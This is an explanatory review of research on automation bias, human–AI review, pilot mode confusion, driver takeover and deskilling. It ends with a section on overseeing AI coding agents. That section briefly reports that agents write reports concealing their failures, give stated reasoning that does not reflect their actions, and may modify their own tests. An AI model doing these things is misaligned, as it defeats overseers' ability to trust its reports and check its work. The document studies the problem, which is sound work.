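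An entire organisation can make errors of commission. The UK Post Office's faulty accounting system showed shortfalls at branches, and the authorities wrongly prosecuted 736 of the sub-postmasters who ran them. Kahn and colleagues point out that those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the system was wrong.

The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They thought a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build confidence in the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

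Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

People often quote these alarming numbers without an important qualification. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, with no measure of how well the same radiologists would have done without any, so some of the gap is the benefit of good advice. The researchers also planted errors in 30% of the later cases, and it is hard to know which way that distorts the result. Frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so those who use a more accurate product might check it even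 less.

A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, measured people's accuracy before and after they saw the AI's feedback, which is a fairer test of its effect. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. If these changes held for any mix of cases, the feedback would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 26% of the time, or about 42% for students. People can therefore suffer from automation bias and still do better with the machine than without it. However, the participants had already given their own answers, which may have given them protection that doctors lack when they see the AI's answer first.

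Junior staff appear to be the most likely to miss a system's mistakes. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast-imaging cases using cancer-risk estimates from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, some of them deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Early-stage residents accounted for the decline, while advanced residents did about as well with wrong estimates as with right ones. Accuracy on the BI-RADS rating fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that difference could have been due to chance.

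### Is the problem trust or effort?

These errors seem to come more from a general tendency to follow advice than from a special trust in computers. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to a human colleague. If too much trust in machines were the cause, a warning should help, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that clinicians in one chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable.

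A rival explanation is that checking is hard work and people have other things to do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that explanations of the output do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally make people trust wrong recommendations more. Explanations also need checking, and an operator who cannot check one can only judge whether it sounds plausible. The 1993 flight simulation also supports this view, because complacency disappeared when participants had no other tasks.

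People also miss obvious things when no machine has advised them. In an experiment that Shin describes, researchers added a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla to a chest scan, and 83% of the radiologists who searched the scan for lung nodules failed to report it. Many had looked straight at the gorilla, but their task determined what they noticed. An AI that marks one spot on a scan might narrow a radiologist's attention in the same way, although the experiment did not test that.

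Trust plays some part. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked until the AI drew attention to it, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. People do not always know why they changed their minds, but the answers suggest that when they seem to be deferring to the AI, they are sometimes taking a useful second look.

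Some researchers doubt that these experiments show a bias. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) discusses an argument by Hullman and colleagues that many of the experiments do not give participants enough information to identify the right answer. Even a perfectly rational person would then fail, and it would be sensible to follow an adviser who is usually right. This objection is strong against experiments that give people unfamiliar puzzles and an unfamiliar machine, but weaker against the radiography study, in which wrong feedback led some participants to give up correct answers they had reached on their own.

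On balance, the evidence suggests that people miss a system's mistakes more because checking is difficult, takes effort and competes with other work than because they believe the system too readily. Trust seems to influence which checks a busy person skips. Telling staff to be more sceptical is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless they also have time to check and something independent to check against. This is one reason designers have tried making people reflect before they see the machine's answer.

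### Does human review improve an AI's decisions?

Hospitals and companies that add a human reviewer to an AI usually assume the two together will do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cite, tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference in performance divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

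| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

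People did better with AI's help, but on average their involvement did not improve on the AI's own performance. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks probably is not. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the role of relative skill with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used similar participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing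 when to overrule the machine.

The hotel reviewers could, in principle, have done much better. If they and the AI made mistakes independently, both would be wrong in only about 12% of cases (0.45 × 0.27), so someone who always chose correctly between their answers would score about 88%. A reviewer's contribution is the number of AI errors they correct minus the number of correct AI answers they spoil. Among 100 hotel reviews, the participants spoiled four more answers than they corrected.

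This way of counting also shows why review gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer of yes-or-no answers can tell a right answer from a wrong one 90% of the time, and reverses every answer that seems wrong. If an AI gives 1,000 answers and 70% are right, the reviewer corrects 270 of the 300 errors and wrongly reverses 70 of the 700 correct answers, which raises accuracy to 90%. If 99% are right, the same reviewer corrects 9 of the 10 errors but wrongly reverses 99 of the 990 correct answers, which lowers accuracy to 90%. To improve on the AI's accuracy in the second case, the reviewer would have to reverse fewer than 1% of the correct answers while catching nine-tenths of the errors.

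A sensible reviewer of a very accurate AI will therefore object only when the evidence is overwhelming, which an observer would find hard to distinguish from rubber-stamping. The reviewer has reason to object on weaker evidence if an objection leads to a second look instead of a reversal, because a mistaken objection then only wastes time, or if some errors are so harmful that catching one justifies a hundred needless checks.

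Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI because they rely on it too little. In a randomised trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and others with only conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that a later trial found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4 for patient-care tasks, and that other recent work suggests larger gains when doctors have some training in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. Models have improved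 a lot since GPT-4, so a doctor who ignored a current one would probably lose more.

Berger and colleagues think the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic because participants in the experiments it covered had little chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people found out whether the answers were right. In experiments without such feedback, people working with AI tended to do worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.17), while in those with feedback they tended to do slightly better (+0.12). Neither average is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when people also saw the AI's explanations, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it.

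This is a plausible account of why explanations alone so often disappoint, since people need to see results before they can learn which explanations to believe. But none of the experiments varied whether participants got feedback, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the results. Feedback is also unavailable in much of operators' work. A radiologist may not learn for years that a scan contained an early cancer, and an operator of a very reliable plant may work a whole career without seeing the failure they are there to catch.

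People and AI work well together when each gives an independent opinion. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, covering over 2,100 realistic written cases, found that groups combining doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. People and machines tend to make different mistakes, so pooling their answers cancels out some of the errors. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion is more likely to repeat its mistakes, which removes much of this advantage.

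## How do operators come to understand a machine, and misunderstand it?

Operators need an internal picture of how a machine works, which psychologists call a *mental model*, to predict what it will do or notice when it has done something odd. They build this model from training, displays and experience of what the machine usually does, and any of these can mislead them. The crew at Three Mile Island had learned to treat a high water level in the pressuriser as a sign that the system was full, which is normally correct. The Lion Air pilots had no model of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

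An operator's mental model is always simpler than the machine. An airliner's autopilot has more combinations of settings than a pilot could memorise, and the pilot can sensibly ignore most of them because they make no difference to the task at hand. A model is good enough if it correctly predicts everything the operator needs to predict, but it is hard to know in advance which details matter. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, cites Javaux and Polson's suggestion that people unconsciously simplify their models by dropping the parts they rarely use. They may need those parts in an emergency.

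Many misunderstandings involve *modes*, which are states of operation in which the same control or display has different meanings. *Mode confusion* occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an airliner in which pilots used the same display window to enter either a vertical speed or a flight-path angle, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. Researchers use the term *automation surprise* when a machine behaves differently from what the operator's model predicts, whether because of mode confusion or for another reason.

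### What pilots did not know about their flight computers

An airliner's *flight management system* can follow a programmed route from just after takeoff until landing. Pilots type the route on a keyboard, or use a separate panel to set a single target such as an altitude or a heading. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude. The system also changes mode without a pilot's command, for example when it reaches a target altitude or when the aircraft's speed is becoming unsafe.

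The researcher Earl Wiener wrote that the most common questions in automated cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" These roughly match perceiving, comprehending and projecting, the three parts of situation awareness. A pilot with a poor mental model of the system can read every display correctly and still be unable to answer the second and third.

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The figures were much lower, at 42% and 11%, among the 19 pilots who had already flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit. The low response rate makes the percentages doubtful, since pilots who had had trouble with the automation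 were perhaps more likely to reply.

In one report, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000. They did not change the figure in the computer, so the aircraft did not start descending at the planned point. Its speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190 by the time they began the descent, and the computer then used a descent rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. For instance, if a pilot asked for too steep a climb, the system switched to a mode that protected the aircraft's speed, and the rate of climb could change dramatically.

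Sarter and Woods tested how deep these gaps were by asking 20 airline pilots to fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had considerable experience of the 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers included situations designed to expose particular misunderstandings, and asked questions during quiet parts of the flight. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

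The pilots did much worse with unusual situations. Early in a takeoff, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, advances the throttles to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back below 64 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again. When the researchers asked how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. One of the other four included this step only because he thought it was standard procedure. A pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has little reason to hold them back. Still, some might have coped in practice, since they were only describing what they would do, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand.

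Some of the pilots who gave the wrong answer could explain the autothrottle's behaviour correctly when asked later. Educational psychologists call this *inert knowledge*, meaning that a person can recite a fact but doesn't think of it when it matters. This matters for judging training, because a written exam would not have revealed the problem in these pilots.

In another test, the aircraft was on its final descent, with the autopilot following radio beams to the runway. The researchers asked the pilots how they would get out of this approach mode if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic. Seven knew no way to do it, and seven more suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. Later the researchers cut off the beam that guides the descent, and its symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although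 they were looking straight at the display. It is hard to notice that something is missing if you don't clearly expect it to be there.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered new targets at least once but forgot to activate the mode that would use them, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots still had deeper gaps in their understanding, apparently because they could manage ordinary flights with a few familiar functions. They seldom met the unusual situations that would have exposed their mistakes, and the displays did little to help them learn from the surprises they did have. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots were overconfident, because the experiment revealed more problems, and worse ones, than the surveys had suggested.

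A simulator study of twenty volunteers cannot show how often such gaps endanger a flight. Pilots can usually retreat to a simpler mode or turn the automation off, as one crew in the survey did when they could not leave approach mode. But they need time, and they have to realise that something is wrong. Sarter and Woods point to the 1990 crash at Bangalore, in which an airliner was in "open descent" mode, which reduces the engines to idle and ignores the altitude limits that the crew has programmed. One of the three ways to activate it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The pilot had apparently done this without realising how close the aircraft was to that target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines idling.

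### How an aircraft can fly through its assigned altitude

Engineers can look for such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. They write down the machine's rules and the operator's simplified version of them, run the two together and search for a situation in which they give different results. Rushby demonstrates this method on an incident that Everett Palmer observed in a NASA study, in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

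A crew flying level at 2,100 feet received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target, which armed a function called altitude capture, and started the climb. With this function armed, the autopilot enters a *capture mode* near the target altitude, levels the aircraft off smoothly, and then switches to holding that altitude. Until capture mode begins, the pilot can change the rate of climb without affecting the altitude limit.

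Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered capture mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to raise the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet a minute. This returned the autopilot to an ordinary climb, but the altitude limit was no longer armed, because the autopilot disarms it on entering capture mode. As the aircraft flew through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, since the function had armed correctly and he had cancelled it himself by turning the wheel.

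Rushby represents the autopilot as a *state machine*, which is a list of possible states together with rules for how each event changes them. Two variables are enough. *M* is the autopilot's mode: climbing at a set vertical speed, climbing at a set airspeed, capturing an altitude or holding one. *A* is true when altitude capture is armed. The pilot's model is another state machine with a single variable, *L*, which is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the target. In this model, *L* becomes true when the pilot arms the function, and stays true until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms it. The two machines agree as long as

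*L* = (*A* or *M* = capture).

The right-hand side is true whenever the aircraft is actually set to level off. The table shows how both machines behave in a slightly simplified version of the incident.

| Event | Autopilot mode (*M*) | Capture armed (*A*) | Aircraft set to level off | Pilot expects it to (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb begins | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
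| Aircraft nears the target | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot changes the climb rate | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The pilot's model is correct for the first three rows, but it combines the second and third into one state, in which the aircraft is going to level off. The same change of climb rate leaves the limit in place in the second row but cancels it in the third. A pilot who knows that capture mode exists may still be surprised if he or she thinks of it as merely the way the autopilot levels off.

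A program called Murφ found this sequence in about a quarter of a second on a 1990s computer by trying the possible events in every order. Rushby's approach covers every possible sequence, but it models the pilot with just two lines of logic. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots, but they can try only a small fraction of the sequences.

A simple change to the display could supply the missing distinction. Suppose the cockpit displayed "will level off" whenever *A* is true or *M* is capture, and "no altitude limit" otherwise. A pilot who looked at this message after each action would always have the correct value for *L*, without needing to understand capture mode. In Palmer's incident, the message would have changed as the captain turned the wheel, with about 900 feet still to climb. Even at 4,000 feet a minute, he would have had roughly 14 seconds to read it and set the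 limit again.

The existing display contained the necessary information. One window showed that the autopilot had entered capture mode, and another went blank because the limit was no longer armed. But these changes appeared only a tenth of a second before the captain moved the wheel, too late for him to react, and he would also have had to know what the blank window meant. In this case, telling him the consequences plainly after he moved the wheel would have been more useful than showing him the name of the mode beforehand.

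Another remedy is to make the autopilot behave as pilots expect. Leveson and Palmer had proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reaches the target, so that changing the climb rate no longer cancels the limit. Rushby tested his version of this repair and found that it created a new surprise. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold its present altitude during the climb, the limit disappeared. After he corrected that, a check with the program Murφ revealed that if the pilot pressed the altitude button a second time to cancel the limit after capture mode had begun, the aircraft would level off anyway. After a further change, the program checked all seven states the combined system could reach and found no disagreement.

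Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the limit could flip at any moment. On the repaired design, a light showing whether altitude capture was armed was enough to prevent surprises, as long as the pilot checked it before every action. But Rushby also cites Degani and Heymann, who describe an autopilot whose displays do not give pilots enough information to predict the effects of certain actions. Training cannot solve that problem, because two states that respond differently look identical to the pilot.

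The method can find traps but cannot certify that a design is free of them. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, and he chose the pilot's model because it seemed plausible. His analysis also leaves out attention, so it cannot show whether a busy pilot would look at the light. Even so, if a reasonable simplification of the manual leads to a surprise within three steps, it is hard to blame the problem entirely on a careless pilot. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews similar techniques that other researchers have since used on many kinds of system.

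### What carries over to AI agents

Rushby's comparison needs a list of the machine's rules, and nobody has such a list for an AI agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so it is impossible to list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. Users can therefore compare their expectations only with what the agent has done so far.

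The method could still be useful for the ordinary software around an agent. A program that controls which files an agent may delete has definite rules, and an engineer could check whether users understand them correctly. The check would cover what the agent is able to do, but it would not help anyone predict which permitted actions the agent will take.

Updates can also make a machine harder to understand. Pilots had a mild form of this problem in the 1990s, when the airline that Sarter and Woods surveyed was using three slightly different versions of its flight software. The versions required different formats for the same instruction, and pilots submitted 54 reports of trouble entering data. The rules for each version were fixed, but when a company replaces the AI model behind an agent, the agent may handle the same request differently in ways that no manual describes, and users may not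 know that anything has changed. One developer in a recent interview study did not know which model the company's agent used, because another team had set it up. Most people learn what an agent can do by using it, and an update can make some of what they learned wrong.

Agents also explain their actions, which should help users understand them better, but the explanations can be false. The altitude display in Palmer's incident, by contrast, was cryptic but accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures. A user who learns from such explanations may become steadily more confident in a mistaken understanding of the agent.

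*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer estimated that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and said that it sounded equally confident when it was wrong. The estimate is an impression, not a measurement, but it illustrates why users may find it hard to tell which explanations to trust.

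Developers often draft a plan with the agent before it writes code. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and judged the work by how good the plan looked. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Hardly any watched the agent closely while it ran. The plan is attractive because it is much shorter than the code, and a developer who helped write it already understands it. But it describes only what the agent is supposed to do, just as the lamp at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve.

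The developers who rely on plans understand one weakness of agents, forgetting, fairly well. One of them had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently, and had adopted detailed written specifications partly to prevent that. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) likewise reports that developers keep the plan in front of the agent throughout a task because they don't trust it to remember its first instructions. The plan protects them much less from an agent that still has its instructions but misinterprets them, or falsely reports having followed them.

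Some developers relied on test results instead of reading the code. This works if the tests cover everything that matters and the agent does not change them, but *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) notes that coding agents may modify their own tests. Others trusted the agent most with work they knew little about. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites research in which developers struggled to tell correct AI-generated work from incorrect work but remained confident in their judgements. The pilots in the 1993 experiment were similarly overconfident, although they had a manual that could have corrected them.

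These interviews took place in mid-2025, and the participants mostly gave their agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. As agents take on longer tasks, a developer who relies on the plan can be wrong about more work they haven't seen. Better models may also follow plans more faithfully, which would make relying on the plan safer on average but departures from it harder to spot.

Developers need a mental model of both the software and the agent, just as a pilot has to understand both the aircraft and the autopilot. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, *Hedwig* (2026) found that 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues that suggests they may be right. Coding agents helped participants complete an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding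 of the code. When the participants later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared, as Bainbridge's account of operators would predict. This loss matters little to developers who can always ask the agent to make the next change, but it does matter when that change is to repair the agent's mistake.

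## Can a person take over when the automation fails?

People who have been watching a system are often slower to notice its failures, and worse at recovering from them, than people who have been controlling it. This is the *out-of-the-loop problem*. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) links it to four effects of automation: operators miss changes in the system, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and lose manual skill. The first two explain why an operator may notice a failure late. The last two can prevent an operator from recovering even after a loud alarm.

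Automation can also hide a problem while it grows. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

The classic experiment comes from Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommended what to do. The experiment had five levels of control, from no help to full automation, like a shorter version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide alone.

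People who had relied on the program took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Everyone could still report the basic facts of the situation, but those who had used more automation understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working things out to passively following the program.

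A single session is too short for anyone's skills to decay, so the delay must have had another cause. The experiment shows less clearly whether low awareness slowed people down, because someone who has stopped paying attention might both score badly on awareness and respond slowly.

Giving people a share in every decision doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, and divided the work between student and computer in ten ways. The students got through the most tasks when they chose the strategy and the computer only helped carry it out. When student and computer both proposed strategies, the students got through fewer tasks than when they planned alone, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions took extra work.

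### How long does a driver need?

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner later told Scientific American that a pilot usually has several minutes to take back control, but "when something pops up in front of your car, you have one second" (*What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*). Pilots sometimes have much less time, as Air France 447 shows, but an aircraft at cruising height is rarely about to hit anything, whereas a car on a busy road often is.

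Researchers usually study takeover in a driving simulator. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game, then an alarm sounds, and the researchers time the participant's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. The average time was typically two or three seconds, but in some studies it was many times longer. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already taken over in the same experiment, and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet.

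The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because slower drivers need more. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The quickest response took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. Some of the slow drivers would surely have responded faster if they had seen a hazard, but the experiment shows how long people may take when the request isn't urgent.

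Taking hold of the wheel is also much easier than driving well again. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after an automated car returned control. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse, so a short reaction time can mean the driver didn't look around first.

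A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres a second, which gives the following distances.

| Time | What happens in that time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 seconds | A typical average response to an alarm | 70 to 110 metres |
| 7 seconds | The longer warning that Gold and colleagues gave | About 250 metres |
| 25.7 seconds | The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment resumes control | About 930 metres |
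| 35 to 40 seconds | Drivers steady their steering | 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres |

Few cars can reliably detect problems a kilometre ahead. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the driver therefore has to limit where the system operates, or make the car slow down and stop by itself if nobody responds.

Takeover experiments start timing the driver when an alarm sounds, so they leave out the hardest part of driving most partly automated cars, which is noticing both the hazard and the car's failure to react when there is no alarm. Brown's car gave no alarm about the lorry because Autopilot had not recognised it.

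Crash investigations suggest that drivers often don't take over. In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The investigation had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough evidence to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact. An attentive driver could probably have avoided many of these crashes or made them less severe.

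These findings count against a design that depends on constant attention. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that nobody would buy a partly automated car just so they could monitor it. But the figures cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. The regulator examined crashes, so it did not count the occasions when a driver took over in time, and people driving without assistance also miss hazards.

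Training might help, although few drivers get any. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) look back at aviation's experience and note that pilots needed to know more about how the automation worked than anyone had expected, and that the automation itself sometimes distracted them.

### Do people lose the skills they need?

Bainbridge predicted that operators' manual skills would decay without use. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this on airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator through routine and unusual situations with varying levels of automation. Most still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft well by hand, even though many said they seldom practised.

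The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. Without the moving map, some lost track of where they were or what they had to do next, and some failed to recognise faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these mental skills only if they stay actively involved while the automation flies. This makes sense, because a pilot who doesn't have to steer can also stop thinking about the route.

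The study can't show that automation caused the weakness, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career and had no comparison group who flew without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at these tasks. The reassuring result about hand-flying is also limited to manoeuvres the pilots had once learned thoroughly, whereas the co-pilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude in an aircraft.

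*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths on the live video of the bowel. Doctors used the system for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared doctors' performance in examinations done without AI during the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

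Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of about a fifth. The doctors were experienced, so it is surprising that their performance fell so quickly.

One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to show them where to look. But the researchers did not randomly assign the use of AI, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the patients but could not adjust for everything.

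Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Doctors who have grown used to the AI's help may search less carefully without it. A reminder might correct that within a day, whereas a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give the AI to a randomly chosen group of doctors, then test everyone on the same recordings without it, with a strong incentive to do well.

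In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) used random assignment to study learning rather than forgetting. They asked 52 software engineers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

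Participants were randomly assigned to use the assistant, so the assistant almost certainly caused the lower scores. The experiment doesn't show how long the gap lasts, or whether it would matter to someone who will always have the assistant. Some AI users learned much more than others. Those who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the assistant write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may just have been more interested in learning. Participants in Balepur and colleagues' experiment with coding agents also came away with a poorer understanding of their own program.

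The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger than the evidence that automation destroys a skill they already have. This supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. Experienced programmers can find an agent's mistake partly because they have made and fixed similar mistakes themselves. Their successors may need to do some work without AI for practice, even when it is slower.

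### Do people cope worse when more is automated?

The experiments so far mostly compare people who have a machine's help with people who don't, but a designer usually has to decide how much help to provide. The *lumberjack effect* is the idea that a higher degree of automation improves ordinary performance but makes things worse when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. According to slides from a lecture hosted by NASA, the damage is greatest at the first failure, when nobody expects it.

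Suppose that extra automation brings a gain *g* each time it works and an additional loss *c* each time it fails, and that it fails in a share *p* of operations. It is worth having if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pc*.

If automation fails once in 10,000 operations, it is worth having as long as the loss from a failure is less than 9,999 times the gain from a success. A system that saves a minute each time is therefore worth having if each failure loses less than about a week of round-the-clock work. A ruined reactor is a far greater loss, but automation that prevents accidents in ordinary operation also brings a far larger gain. So even if the lumberjack effect is real, less automation is not necessarily safer.

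Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published the main evidence for the effect, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in 2014. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse.

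| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

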